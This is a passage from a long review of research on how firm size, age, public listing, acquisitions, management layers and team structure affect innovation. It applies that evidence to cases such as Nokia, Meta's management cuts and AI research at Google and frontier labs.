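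These two numbers are much less informative than they look. The statistical model included a separate baseline for every studio and every calendar year. If a studio released its first game in 1995, its age in any year is that year minus 1995, so age adds no new information to the model. Accordingly, when Tschang and Ertug added age, the share of variation that the model explained stayed the same to three decimal places, and so did the published estimate for every other variable. Only the constant, the model's starting score, changed. The apparent effect of age depends on which calendar year the software leaves out to make the calculation possible. In the raw data, older studios had slightly better reviews for both kinds of game.

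Their finding about staff does not have this flaw. In older studios, original games tended to get worse reviews when the lead team had been at the studio for longer. If one studio was ten years older than another, an extra year of average service went with a change in score that was about 0.9 points worse at the older one. This difference is small, since scores typically varied by about 13 points. The sample also left out most small studios, because a studio counted only in years when it released both an original game and a sequel or licensed one. Still, the result suggests that hiring can help an ageing firm stay innovative, and when a lab doubles its staff in a year, at least half of them are new.

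Some firms also remain more innovative than others as they age. *Citations or dollars?* (Xu, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) valued the patents of 7,440 firms by how a firm's share price moved when each patent was issued, then ranked the firms by their most valuable patent. About half of the firms in the top 5% during their first five years of patenting were also in the top 5% afterwards. Large firms have an advantage on this measure, because they have more chances to produce a valuable patent and a small percentage rise in their share price is worth more dollars. But early leaders kept their places more often than they should have if firms declined with age as regularly as popular accounts suggest.

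### Firms that sell shares to the public

Many technology companies go public while they are growing fast. If they become more cautious afterwards, employees may blame the new managers when the real cause is the new shareholders. It is also possible that neither is to blame. A company often goes public just after a breakthrough, when its recent patents are unusually good, so its next ones would probably be worse anyway.

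*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011) compares American firms that went public with firms that filed to do so but withdrew and stayed private. All of them filed between 1985 and 2003. Of those with patents, 1,488 completed the listing and 323 withdrew. The two groups were similar in size, age and patent quality when they filed, but the firms that withdrew might still have had worse prospects in ways the records do not show.

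Firms often withdraw because the stock market falls while they are trying to sell the shares. Bernstein therefore used the movement of the NASDAQ, an index dominated by technology shares, in the two months after each filing. A firm cannot control whether the market drops, so a drop works a little like a coin toss that keeps some firms private. Economists call a factor used in this way an instrumental variable.

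An example based on his shows why it helps. Suppose equal numbers of strong, middling and weak firms file to go public. If they all stayed private, their later patents would score 3, 2 and 1. Listing lowers any firm's score by 1. Strong firms always list and weak firms always withdraw, while middling firms list only if the market rises.

| Type of firm | If the market rises | If the market falls |
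|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lists, scores 2 | Lists, scores 2 |
| Middling | Lists, scores 1 | Withdraws, scores 2 |
| Weak | Withdraws, scores 1 | Withdraws, scores 1 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Comparing the columns shows that firms that met a rising market score 0.33 lower on average than those that met a falling one. The market changed the decision of only one firm in three, so the true loss from listing is 0.33 divided by one-third, or 1. Simply comparing listed with withdrawn firms would wrongly suggest that listing makes patents better, because listed firms average 1.67 and withdrawn firms 1.33 if rises and falls are equally common.

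A simple comparison of the real data also showed no difference between listed and withdrawn firms, but Bernstein found a large one when he used the market movements. He scored each patent by its citations relative to other patents from the same year and field, so that an average patent scores 1. The firms had averaged 1.91 before filing, and listing lowered their average over the next five years by 0.83, or 43.5%. He rounds this up to 50% in his summary, while Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, puts it at about 40%. Bernstein detected no change in the number of patents. The firms' most-cited patents also got worse, so the lower average was not just the result of adding trivial patents.

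The method works only if a two-month fall in the market affects a firm's later patents solely through the decision to list. A fall in technology shares may also signal worse opportunities for research, but these should affect the whole field, so scoring patents against others in the same field removes much of the problem. Bernstein also found that firms hit by a sharp fall had previously looked like other firms that filed in the same year, and that market movements after the decision did not predict patent quality. These checks make his result more convincing than any of the comparisons by size or age. The result applies most directly to firms whose decision depended on the market, and less to those that would have listed anyway.

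Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a firm if it listed, and those who left had produced better patents than those who stayed. The quality of the remaining inventors' patents fell by 48%. Listed firms also hired more new inventors. In the five years after filing, they acquired about 7,500 patents by taking over other companies and produced about 30,000 themselves. The purchased patents were better on average and more often in fields new to the firm. The published version, Bernstein (2015), reports the same pattern of departures, hiring and acquisitions. A listed firm may therefore still bring new things to market, with more of the exploration done in start-ups that it later buys.

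Bernstein considers two explanations for the decline. Inventors may try less hard, or leave, once they can sell their shares and own a smaller part of their next inventions. Or executives may choose safer projects because shareholders understand them more easily. He found some support for the second, since the decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from shareholders. However, firms do not combine the two jobs at random, and the combination may be more common where a confident founder is still in charge.

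This is evidence that a firm's owners can make it more cautious, but it does not rule out managers as a cause. A listed company has to report regularly to investors and may add management layers to do so, and Bernstein did not measure those layers. The result also may not hold in industries that depend heavily on outside finance, where listed firms have tended to have more and better patents than similar private ones. Frontier labs need enormous sums for computing, so a lab such as Anthropic, which has moved towards a share listing, could gain more from the money it raises than the firms in Bernstein's sample did.

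### Larger teams

A firm can grow by adding people to each project or by adding projects. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied the first kind of growth in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to see whether later work built on each one as a new starting point or as an addition to earlier work.

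Their disruption index compares three groups of later works. Some cite the new work but none of the earlier works in its reference list (*a*). Others cite both the new work and something in that list (*b*), and others cite something in the list but ignore the new work (*c*). The index is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*)

A work's disruption score is close to 1 if people stop citing the older sources once the new work appears, and close to −1 if they always cite the two together. As teams grew from one person to 50, papers fell by about 70 percentile points in disruption, patents by 30 and software by 50. Most of the difference remained when the same people were compared on small and large teams, so it didn't arise simply because more original people prefer to work alone.

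Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli later criticised the index because reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which pushes it towards zero even if the work is no less original. If *a* is 30, *b* is 10 and *c* is 60, then *D* is 0.2. If a longer reference list raised *c* to 120, *D* would fall to 0.125. Teams have grown over the same decades, so some of the apparent effect of team size may come from longer reference lists. Comparing the same people in different teams may not fully correct for this, because a person's larger teams may come later in their career, when reference lists were longer.

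Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation, which is that people form large teams for projects that need them, such as building a particle detector, and these projects often test or extend an existing theory. A team of three could not have done the same work more disruptively. The study is a reason to keep some teams small, and a large firm can do that. A lab with 4,000 people can give a five-person team an odd idea to pursue, and probably more computing power than a start-up could.

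### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Damanpour counted innovations, Akcigit and Kerr counted patents per employee, and Knott and Vieregger measured revenue. All three results can be right about the same firm if it introduces many new products, files few patents for its size and earns a lot from each improvement. A company deciding how large to become may care about its total innovation, but a government reviewing a merger should care more about whether the same people and money would have produced more in separate firms.

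The quality of patents is also hard to compare. In the data Xu and colleagues used, the correlation between a patent's citations by other patents and investors' estimate of its value was only 0.09. The patent for the first home video game ranked above 98% of patents from its year by citations, but above only 17% by market value. Pfizer's patent for Viagra ranked above 66% by citations and 99% by market value. A researcher could therefore find that firms decline with age when judged by citations but not when judged by market value. Citations are the better guide to exploratory innovation, since they at least record whether other inventors built on the work.

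Comparisons by age can also mislead because the older groups leave out firms that failed. Suppose that 100 start-ups include ten brilliant ones, which each produce five good ideas a year, and 90 ordinary ones, which each produce one. The average is 1.4. Over the next 20 years every firm becomes half as inventive, but most of the ordinary ones close, leaving eight brilliant firms and 12 ordinary ones. The survivors average 1.3 good ideas a year, so comparing old firms with young ones would show almost no decline, even though each survivor's output had halved.

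Takeovers can cause the opposite error. If large companies buy the most inventive start-ups, those start-ups never become old independent firms, and the old firms that remain look less inventive than the original group as a whole. Bernstein avoided this by tracking patents even after the firms were acquired, which mattered because about a quarter of his firms were bought within five years. Most comparisons by age cannot track acquired firms as thoroughly.

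The evidence on size applies only loosely to frontier labs. The median firm that Akcigit and Kerr studied had about 70 employees, and their data end in 1997. OpenAI and Anthropic became many times larger than that while they were still young, so their staff have had little time to settle into the routines that Sørensen and Stuart described. But Balasubramanian and Lee found that patent quality falls fastest with firm age in active fields, and AI is one, so those routines could become harmful within a few years.

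## Are management layers the cause, and does removing them help?

Studies that compare different structures directly, or follow the same people as the structure around them changes, give little support to the idea that the number of management layers itself harms innovation. Centralised decisions, competition for funds inside the firm and fear of superiors look more harmful. These studies are better evidence than comparisons of firms by size, which cannot show whether managers are to blame because large firms differ from small ones in many other ways. Large technology companies have been cutting managers since 2023, but none has shown that it became more innovative as a result.

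### Layers, rules and central control

Fariborz Damanpour's 1991 review combined earlier studies to test which of 13 characteristics of an organisation were linked to innovation. Ten had a statistically significant link. For example, centralised organisations innovated less, while those whose managers welcomed change innovated more, as did those with a larger share of managers among their staff. The number of levels in the hierarchy, the amount of formalisation and the managers' length of service had no reliable link with innovation on average.

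An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects that cancel out. Written rules had opposite results in manufacturers and service organisations, and layers could also have different effects in different organisations. Some earlier research did find less innovation in taller hierarchies, according to *Innovation across types of organization* (León Mendoza, 2015). The paper's own analysis of 1,693 firms concerns specialisation, meaning the number of different occupations in an organisation. Specialisation had a correlation of 0.39 with the adoption of new technical methods and products, so it accounts for about 15% of the variation in adoption between firms. A variety of occupations was also one of the reasons Brazilian firms hired managers. Firms with many kinds of specialist may therefore have both more innovation and more management, and would find it hardest to do without the managers.

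Later research has further weakened the case against bureaucracy. *The Neo-Weberian contingency theory of innovation*, by Patwardhan, Ford and Clarke, cites a review of articles from 1990 to 2009 in which Damanpour and Deepa Aravind concluded that bureaucracy "may not necessarily inhibit innovation". It also describes a 2010 study of Canadian firms by Bulent Menguc and Seigyoung Auh. Firms with a more informal structure produced more incremental innovation but no more radical innovation, which is nearly the reverse of the popular view.

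Several links between formalisation, the number of levels and decentralisation have also weakened since the late twentieth century, according to *Dimensional Research on Organization Structure*, a combined analysis of many studies. The number of layers in a firm is therefore a weaker guide to who makes its decisions than it was a few decades ago.

Small studies can mislead in either direction. *The Adoption of Radical and Incremental Innovations* looked at 40 footwear manufacturers and found that neither decentralised decision-making nor managers' attitudes to change were linked to the adoption of radical or incremental new processes. But with 40 firms, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. *Phases of the adoption of innovation in organizations* (2006) used about 1,200 American public organisations and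 found that top managers' attitudes to innovation did matter, more than their age, education and similar traits.

Like the reviews of firm size, nearly all of this research counts the innovations organisations adopted rather than those they invented. It also compares different organisations at a single point in time, so it cannot show what would happen if a particular firm changed its structure.

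### Research after a takeover

*Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) examines such a change in companies that agreed to join a conglomerate, a group of businesses in different industries under one headquarters. Seru notes that headquarters can move money from one division to another. Researchers in a division know more about their projects than headquarters does, and if they fear losing their budget, they have a reason to make those projects look better than they are. Senior managers know this, so they may avoid novel research, where exaggeration is hardest to detect.

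As with firms that go public, a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a conglomerate may buy a company just after the company has had its one big idea. So Seru used companies whose mergers collapsed as a control group. He read news reports about each failed deal and kept only those that failed for reasons unrelated to research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. He then compared how much patents changed at these companies and at those whose mergers went through.

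Suppose both groups averaged ten citations per patent before the deal. If the companies that stayed independent later averaged nine, and those that joined a conglomerate averaged three, the merger would have lowered the second group's average by six citations per patent, or 60% of its earlier average. Seru found a decline of about this size. He calls this measure novelty, though citations measure influence more directly than originality.

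Companies that merged with a firm in their own line of business showed no such decline. They too had usually gained new bosses and become part of a larger company, so neither size nor an extra layer can easily explain the result. The decline was larger where the conglomerate already moved a lot of money between its divisions, which fits Seru's explanation. Inventors left at similar rates in both groups. Most of the decline came from those who stayed, as the influence of an average inventor's patents fell by more than half.

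The conglomerates seem to have noticed the decline, because after the mergers they formed more alliances and joint ventures with other companies. About 40% of the decline occurred where the buyer did this, so some of the adventurous research had probably moved elsewhere. Seru found no difference between the two groups in profits or share prices. *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tended to let their divisions control their own research budgets. A firm could do this without removing any managers.

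The main weakness is the control group, since Seru had to judge from news reports why each deal failed. However, Koh, Wang and You (2020) found a similar decline in acquired companies. They disagree with Seru about conglomerates as a whole. In their data, conglomerates spent less on research than single-industry firms but got more innovation from it. Conglomerates did better still when their divisions used related technologies or when senior executives coordinated their research. A company can apparently become less inventive when it is bought, even if the conglomerate that bought it remains good at research.

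Central control of research also has advantages. *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations* (2011) examined 1,290 listed companies and 594,903 patents. It measured centralisation by whether headquarters or the inventing unit owned the patents, and by whether the company had a central laboratory. Centralised research tended to be broader and more scientific than decentralised research, but less responsive to the immediate needs of each business. A central laboratory can pay for work that no single division would support. The danger Seru describes arises when headquarters makes researchers compete for money that it could take away the next year. A frontier lab that rations computing power among its research teams could have the same problem, even if it has few management layers.

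### Flat and tall research teams

Lingfei Wu and James Evans, who had earlier studied large and small teams, also looked at how teams of the same size divide their work. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, used 89,575 statements from scientific papers that list what each author did. They sorted the authors into leaders, who did things such as conceiving the study, designing it and writing it up, and supporters, who mainly collected data, ran analyses or gave comments. Their measure of flatness is

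lead ratio = authors with a leading role ÷ all authors

A team of eight with two leaders has a lead ratio of 0.25 and counts as tall. If six of the eight help to lead, the ratio is 0.75 and the team is flat.

Most papers have no such statement, so the researchers trained a model to estimate the ratio from other information and applied it to more than 16 million papers. Flat teams were more likely to combine topics in unusual ways and less likely to produce work that later scientists treated as an addition to existing ideas. Papers by tall teams received more citations in their first ten years, but those by flat teams received more after 20 years. Leaders published more in tall teams, and supporters published more in flat ones.

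These patterns held when the same scientist moved between teams, with team size and members' career stages held constant, so they don't arise only because more original people prefer flat teams. But Xu, Wu and Evans say that "the causality of these patterns remains unclear". The type of project may determine how the team is structured. A scientist who already knows exactly what to test needs people to run the tests, while one with a vague new idea needs people to help think it through. The second project would have a flatter team and a more original result, even if the flat structure did nothing to make the work original.

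The estimates are also rough. The correlation between the estimated and actual lead ratios was 0.66, so the model captured less than half of the variation. The lead ratio also doesn't measure management layers. Eight researchers who design a study together may all report to the same director, and two friends with no formal rank may assign tasks to six assistants. If the finding is causal, a firm could benefit by letting more junior researchers design experiments, without changing its reporting lines. Xu, Wu and Evans make a similar suggestion, and point out that reorganising tasks does not require hiring or firing anyone.

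### How Nokia's managers hid bad news

Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone, and about a third in 2010. It left the phone business in 2013. People often blame complacent executives or slow bureaucracy. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) gives a more specific explanation, based on 76 interviews with Nokia managers, Nokia engineers and outside experts. Quy Huy is the INSEAD professor who had earlier defended middle managers.

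Nokia's top executives knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive wanted touch screens and raised the subject repeatedly. But they did not know how far Nokia was from being able to make a good touch-screen phone. Its main operating system, Symbian, was old and hard to work with. Nokia ran 40 to 50 phone projects a year, and the software teams kept altering Symbian to suit individual phones instead of rebuilding it.

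Middle managers knew this but were afraid to report it. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues, and another executive who struck a table so hard that fruit flew off it. One software manager lost some of his responsibilities after telling executives that their schedule was impossible, because somebody else was always willing to promise more. Frequent reorganisations, in which people had to reapply for their jobs, added to the fear. A manager recalled a supervisor asking for the points on a chart to be moved to make progress look better, and said, "Top management was directly lied to." Units that knew they would be late sometimes waited for another unit to admit a delay, then used it as cover for their own.

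False reports also affected what executives chose to do. One executive said that phones a year or two late were always supposed to be one or two months from completion. Executives had little reason to start a six-month repair of the software when the phone seemed only two months away. They therefore kept asking for the next phone, which left the software teams less time to fix Symbian and gave their managers more to hide. Nokia's first touch-screen phone came out about 18 months late. The N97, which Nokia launched in 2009 to beat the iPhone, worked so badly that one executive called it a "total fiasco".

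A long chain of managers can make this kind of distortion worse. A software manager at Nokia might be five levels below the chief executive, with four managers in between. Suppose a project is 12 months late and each of those four passes on only 60% of the delay reported to them. The chief executive hears of a delay of about a month and a half (12 × 0.6⁴). With two managers in between, the figure would be a little over four months. Reducing the managers' fear would help far more in this example than removing two of them. If all four remained but felt safe enough to report 95% of what they heard, the chief executive would hear of a delay of almost ten months.

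Nokia's experience supports that conclusion, because dismissing every middle manager would have left the engineers facing the same top executives. The software units also dealt with those executives directly, and in those meetings too, people were afraid to speak up. One manager wanted to object to an impossible deadline, but his heart raced at the thought of challenging the executives, and he said nothing.

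The few managers who did speak frankly tended to have long service, money and achievements of their own, so they depended less on Nokia for their status. Executives mostly dismissed their warnings and preferred newer staff with a more positive attitude. Vuori and Huy suggest that firms might keep successful, long-serving managers partly because they are more willing to report bad news. A firm that flattens by cutting its most expensive managers may lose these people, and the cuts will frighten those who remain.

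Nokia's executives also could not check what they heard, because none of them had real expertise in software. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs at Apple, who frightened his staff too but spent part of every day for six months helping to refine the iPhone's display. His managers could not easily mislead him about it. So fear alone does not explain why Nokia failed and Apple succeeded.

Economic motives contributed too. One executive said he could not publicly admit that Symbian needed replacing because he feared that sales would fall while the new system was still years away. This fear is close to the replacement effect. Nokia also chose to keep its own software when Samsung adopted Google's Android and prospered.

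The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had lost. People explaining a famous failure may remember more fear than they felt, and middle managers have a reason to say that they were too frightened to tell the truth. To limit this bias, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events, and sought specific incidents rather than general impressions. They also found support in sources from the time, including private notes from 2005 to 2007 and a 2007 consultant's report that described a lack of courage at the company.

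Vuori and Huy's other checks are weaker. They showed their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former Nokia managers, but only 37 replied, of whom 34 agreed. People are also more likely to agree with an account that spreads the blame widely. There is good evidence that fear distorted reports inside Nokia. It is much less clear how much this contributed to the company's decline, since they studied only one firm and do not claim that fear was the only cause.

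Nokia later made a radical change with its hierarchy still in place. Between 2007 and 2013, it went from making phones to making network equipment. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) attributes this partly to how the company managed its top executives' emotions.

### What technology companies have cut

Rajan and Wulf found that large American firms were already becoming flatter in the 1980s and 1990s, long before the recent cuts. Their study used records of jobs, reporting lines and pay, so it cannot show whether the flatter firms became more innovative. Removing a layer also does not always give people lower down more freedom. A chief executive who removes a deputy may let the division heads decide for themselves, or may start making the deputy's decisions personally. The second choice makes the firm both flatter and more centralised, and in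 Damanpour's review, centralisation was associated with less innovation.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, began the current round of management cuts. In early 2023 it laid off thousands of people, particularly middle managers (Stephenson, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg wants to flatten Meta's management structure*). Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called 2023 the "Year of Efficiency" and said he wanted a "stronger and more nimble organization". Meta's profits rose that year, but layoffs save money on pay whether or not the remaining staff work better. Its later products don't clearly show whether the cuts helped either, because Meta also spent heavily on computing and eventually rebuilt its AI unit.

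In September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each part of the company to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. Lazarus (2025), in *Senior leaders are feeling the burden of cuts to middle management*, writes that Jassy and Zuckerberg both promoted flatter structures as a way to reduce bureaucracy and encourage innovation.

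Raising the ratio of individual contributors to managers by 15% means cutting about 13% of managers if the number of contributors stays the same. For example, a division with 805 contributors and 115 managers has seven contributors per manager. The target would raise that to 8.05, which allows for 100 managers. The division could also reach the target by hiring 121 more contributors or giving some managers a new job title, so meeting it doesn't necessarily make decisions faster.

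Google cut vice-president and manager roles by 10% in 2024, according to Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises*. In August 2025 it told employees that it had 35% fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier and wanted to be more efficient as it grew. Many of those managers stayed on as individual contributors. Such a cut may not remove a layer. If three managers with two subordinates each become one team, one of them now manages eight people, and a proposal from any of the eight still passes through as many levels as before. The change may be sensible, since managing two people is rarely a full-time job, but it does not test whether long chains of command slow innovation.

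Microsoft also said that reducing management layers was one aim when it laid off thousands of people in 2025. According to Axios, the main purpose of such cuts across the industry seems to be saving money as companies spend huge sums on AI. That makes it harder to judge the effect of removing managers, because a company under pressure to save money may also cancel its riskiest projects. Its employees would then see less exploration in a flatter firm, even if the flatter structure wasn't the cause.

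These companies have reported how many managers they removed and sometimes what they hoped to gain. None has published figures from before and after the cuts on how many exploratory projects it started, how long they took to approve or how many succeeded. A company of this size could test the effect without much difficulty. It could remove management layers in some divisions a year before others, choose the order at random, and compare the two groups' new projects during that year.

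Past attempts to remove managers give some reason to doubt that it helps. Stephenson, who teaches management at Clarkson University, notes that the online shop Zappos eliminated all its managers in 2014 and has slowly added some back. Other companies that tried flat structures ended up with unclear roles, conflicts and unofficial hierarchies, and returned to official ones. Stephenson expects that cutting middle managers will not, by itself, make a company much more efficient. The successful flat firms cited in such discussions are few, and many of them were flat from the beginning, so they provide little evidence of what happens when a company with tens of thousands of employees and established procedures suddenly removes the people who ran those procedures.

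### Who does the managers' work afterwards?

Axios reports that Gusto, a payroll company for small and medium-sized employers, examined 8,500 small businesses and found that the number of individual contributors per manager rose from a little over three in 2019 to nearly six in 2025. Managers' share of the staff therefore fell from just under a quarter to about 15%. Often a manager left and another took over the team, without the firm dismissing anyone.

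Gusto also found that industries with more managers had higher productivity per worker, but those industries may also have better-paid staff or more equipment, which could explain the difference. Restaurants and hotels were among the first to assign more employees to each manager, and they did so because wages were rising, so Gusto's figures are weak evidence about research. A business with 20 employees may also have no middle managers to remove, since its managers report directly to the owner.

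Larger organisations show signs of strain at the top. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, 41% of employees said their organisation had cut management layers. Nearly half of senior executives doubted they could manage everything expected of them, as did 40% of chief executives, and 37% of employees felt directionless. Lazarus connects these answers to the loss of middle managers, who used to relieve executives of some work and explain executives' plans to everyone else.

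The survey does not establish that connection, because the 37% includes people at organisations that cut no layers and there is no separate figure for each group. Korn Ferry also sells advice on leadership, so it has an interest in finding that leaders are struggling. Still, removing a layer unavoidably adds some load for the managers above it. Suppose an executive with six direct reports spends half of a 40-hour week on them, or three hours and 20 minutes each. If the firm removes the layer below and the executive has 15 direct reports, the same 20 hours allow an hour and 20 minutes each. Exploratory projects could suffer most, because an executive needs longer to understand an unfamiliar proposal than a routine one.

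### Can AI do the coordinating?

Some executives expect AI to take over enough of managers' work to avoid this overload. After laying off nearly half its staff in early 2026, Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, set out a plan to coordinate work through AI instead of layers of managers. Block argues that a hierarchy mostly carries information up and down, and that an AI system with access to a company's records could do so faster. This is still only a plan, and Block has not shown that it leads to more or better new products.

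Economists have started to work out when such a change would pay. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that assigns each task to whichever person or AI system costs less, counting the risk of mistakes. An AI system costs a lot to develop but can do the same job in many places, so its cost per use falls as the firm uses it more.

For example, a human coordinator for one team might cost $200,000 a year and make mistakes that cost another $20,000, for a total of $220,000. An AI system might cost $1 million a year to develop and maintain, plus $30,000 for each team that uses it and $100,000 per team in mistakes. With ten teams, the AI system costs $230,000 per team, so the firm should keep its human coordinators. With 20 teams, it costs $180,000 per team, so the firm should replace them all. The switch is sudden because, in the simplest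 version of the model, the firm gives the whole task to the cheaper option. If the AI system's mistakes cost $150,000 per team, human coordinators would be cheaper even with 20 teams.

Banerjee and colleagues also show that AI can make the cheapest hierarchy flatter, but this result depends heavily on their assumption that, once AI is available, any hierarchy taller than the best all-human one could lose a layer without costing more. Under that assumption, AI never makes a taller hierarchy necessary and may make a shorter one preferable. If the firm still needs the same number of people doing the work, each remaining manager must direct more people. For example, if the imaginary firm of 400 people went from three management layers to two, its average span would have to rise from seven to between 18 and 19.

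Their model does not show that AI makes such spans workable. It treats a manager mainly as a cost that varies with rank, and leaves out most of how managers gather knowledge, pass on difficult problems and share decision-making authority. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not estimate AI's effect on any actual firm.

There are few direct observations. Axios mentions a study in which AI freed some of managers' time because employees took some questions to the AI instead of their manager. This could help a manager lead a larger team, but it doesn't show that the manager is unnecessary. Axios also says it is unclear whether AI is really replacing managers' work.

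AI is likely to do some parts of a middle manager's job much better than others. It can summarise progress, find two teams that are building the same tool, and tell an engineer whom to ask. At Spotify, it might have shown Raemon in the first week that someone in another office had started on the same project. Deciding which of them should stop would have been harder, because that takes authority that both sides accept. So does choosing between two research directions when nobody yet knows which will succeed. An AI system can recommend an answer, but if the chief executive has to confirm every recommendation, the company becomes more centralised. The system might also favour proposals that resemble past successes, which would make it worse than a good manager at recognising exploratory ones.

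At Nokia, an AI system that summarised managers' reports would have passed on the same false optimism, only faster. One that read the code and test results directly could have shown executives, who could not judge the software themselves, that the phones were not nearly ready. But Nokia's employees already suspected that the company was reading their e-mails, and they avoided writing down what they really thought. People who fear what an AI system will report about them will probably hide bad news from it too.

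## Google and Meta: AI research inside large companies

Google and Meta can afford more computing power and more researchers than almost any other company, but smaller AI labs have sometimes overtaken them. Both companies have a long hierarchy and a very profitable advertising business, so either the hierarchy or the profits could be to blame. Another possible cause is that building a frontier model requires many teams to improve the same model, while a large company can usually let its teams work on separate products.

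### Many teams, one model

Nathan Lambert, who has trained language models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in his Interconnects newsletter essay *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* why improvements are harder to add to pretraining than to post-training. In pretraining, a lab trains a model on an enormous amount of data. In post-training, it trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining costs so much that a lab does only a few large runs a year, and anyone with a better design or better data has to get it into one of them. A lab can add improvements to post-training all year.

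The improvements can also interfere with one another. Suppose 20 teams each propose one change to the next model. Each change can go in or stay out, so the lab has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible models to choose from. Tülu 3, a post-training project that Lambert worked on in 2024, evaluated about 1,000 versions in roughly four months, which would be enough to try every combination of only ten changes.

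A few people who understand the whole model therefore have to judge which changes belong together. It is easy to add people who collect data or write tests, but Lambert thinks it is practically impossible to spread the final decisions about design and pretraining data across a large group.

People want their own work in the final model, and Lambert warns labs not to include it just to keep them happy. Suppose 12 of the 20 changes would each improve the model by one point and the other eight would each make it one point worse. A lab that accepts everything gains four points. A core team that judges each change correctly 80% of the time accepts, on average, 9.6 good changes and 1.6 bad ones, for a gain of eight points.

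People who want their work included can do more damage when they can also block the release. In the approval chains that Sah and Stiglitz described, an extra reviewer could only reject projects, but a director who refuses to approve a model until it includes their own team's results can make the model worse. Lambert expects a lab to fall apart if its senior directors behave this way.

He lists several other failures. Some labs try to release too many models, or add so many people that nobody can concentrate on a specific goal. Some judge progress by a single test and neglect everything it doesn't measure. Leaders sometimes order a team to adopt a technique that the team's experiments don't support. The technique can still work, since many do, but the order sets a bad precedent. A lab with these problems may produce a lot of good research but be unable to combine it into a leading model.

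None of this is an argument for removing managers, since in Lambert's account success depends on good decisions by technical leads and managers, and on protecting the training team from the company's other goals. He wants the core team to stay small as the company grows, ideally in one room. He wants a separate group for long-term research, because the training team cares only about the next model or two. Holmström had recommended a similar separation, but because it is hard to reward routine and risky work in the same team.

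The evidence for all this is hard to check. Lambert relies partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier labs, and his own project had just over 20 authors. He also infers that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google have healthy cultures from the pace of their releases, so those releases cannot be used as evidence that healthy cultures produce good models. The problem may also be temporary, because one reader suggested that labs might learn to train parts of a model separately and join them, which would make the result depend less on a handful of leaders.

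### Google's early lead and late chatbot

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. All eight authors had left the company by 2023, several of them to found start-ups. Google initially kept its technical lead. According to Patel and Nishball's *Google Gemini Eats The World* (2023), its Meena model was briefly the best large language model in the world before the Covid pandemic. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than 65 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on more than 60 times as much text. Google had therefore lost its lead in scale more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and approval to release a chatbot could not have restored it.

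Even so, Google could have released a chatbot first. It demonstrated one called LaMDA in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but kept it from the public. Former and current employees have given different reasons for such caution.

Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) write in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but could not release it because Google was afraid of disrupting its core search business. They cite a post by an engineer known as Tibo, who spent nine years at Google and DeepMind. Tibo now works for a competitor, running OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

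Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave employees a different reason in December 2022. He said that Google had to move more cautiously than a start-up because its reputation would suffer more if a chatbot gave people wrong information. This concern is hard to separate from fear for the search business, because Google's advertising income depends on people trusting its answers.

Employees have complained about approvals too. In *The maze is in the mouse* (2023), Praveen Seshadri, whose start-up Google bought in 2020, described a maze of approvals, legal reviews and meetings that kept capable people from getting much done. He thought constantly growing advertising income hid the problem. But Seshadri worked on tools for building business apps, so his essay is evidence about Google in general, not about why it held back a chatbot.

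Google's reaction to ChatGPT suggests that the approvals were not the main obstacle. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch and opened it to the public in March 2023. The company had much the same managers and procedures as before, so evidently these did not prevent fast work when top executives wanted it. The replacement effect would predict this, since Google had less to gain from protecting search once a rival threatened it anyway.

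Concern about reputation could also explain the timing. Once millions of people were using a chatbot that made mistakes, Google risked less by releasing another. Some risk remained, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply after Bard got a fact about a telescope wrong in its first advertisement. The speed of Google's response therefore doesn't show which worry mattered more, but it suggests that senior executives had made the decision to wait.

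### One lab, and then a wave of departures

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. The two had been developing language models separately. After the merger they worked on one family of models, Gemini, and shared the computing power to train it. The merger made Google's research more centralised, and Damanpour's review found that centralisation was associated with less innovation. But if Lambert is right that a few people must decide what goes into a frontier model, one group with that authority should do better than two competing labs.

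Google recovered, but slowly. Interconnects ranks it as the last of the successful labs to find a good way of working, after reorganisations and muddled launches such as Bard. Kan and colleagues write that by November 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". That was two and a half years after the merger, and other things had also changed. SemiAnalysis noted that Google had trained Gemini 3 on its own chips. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's authors, had returned in 2024 and become one of Gemini's leaders.

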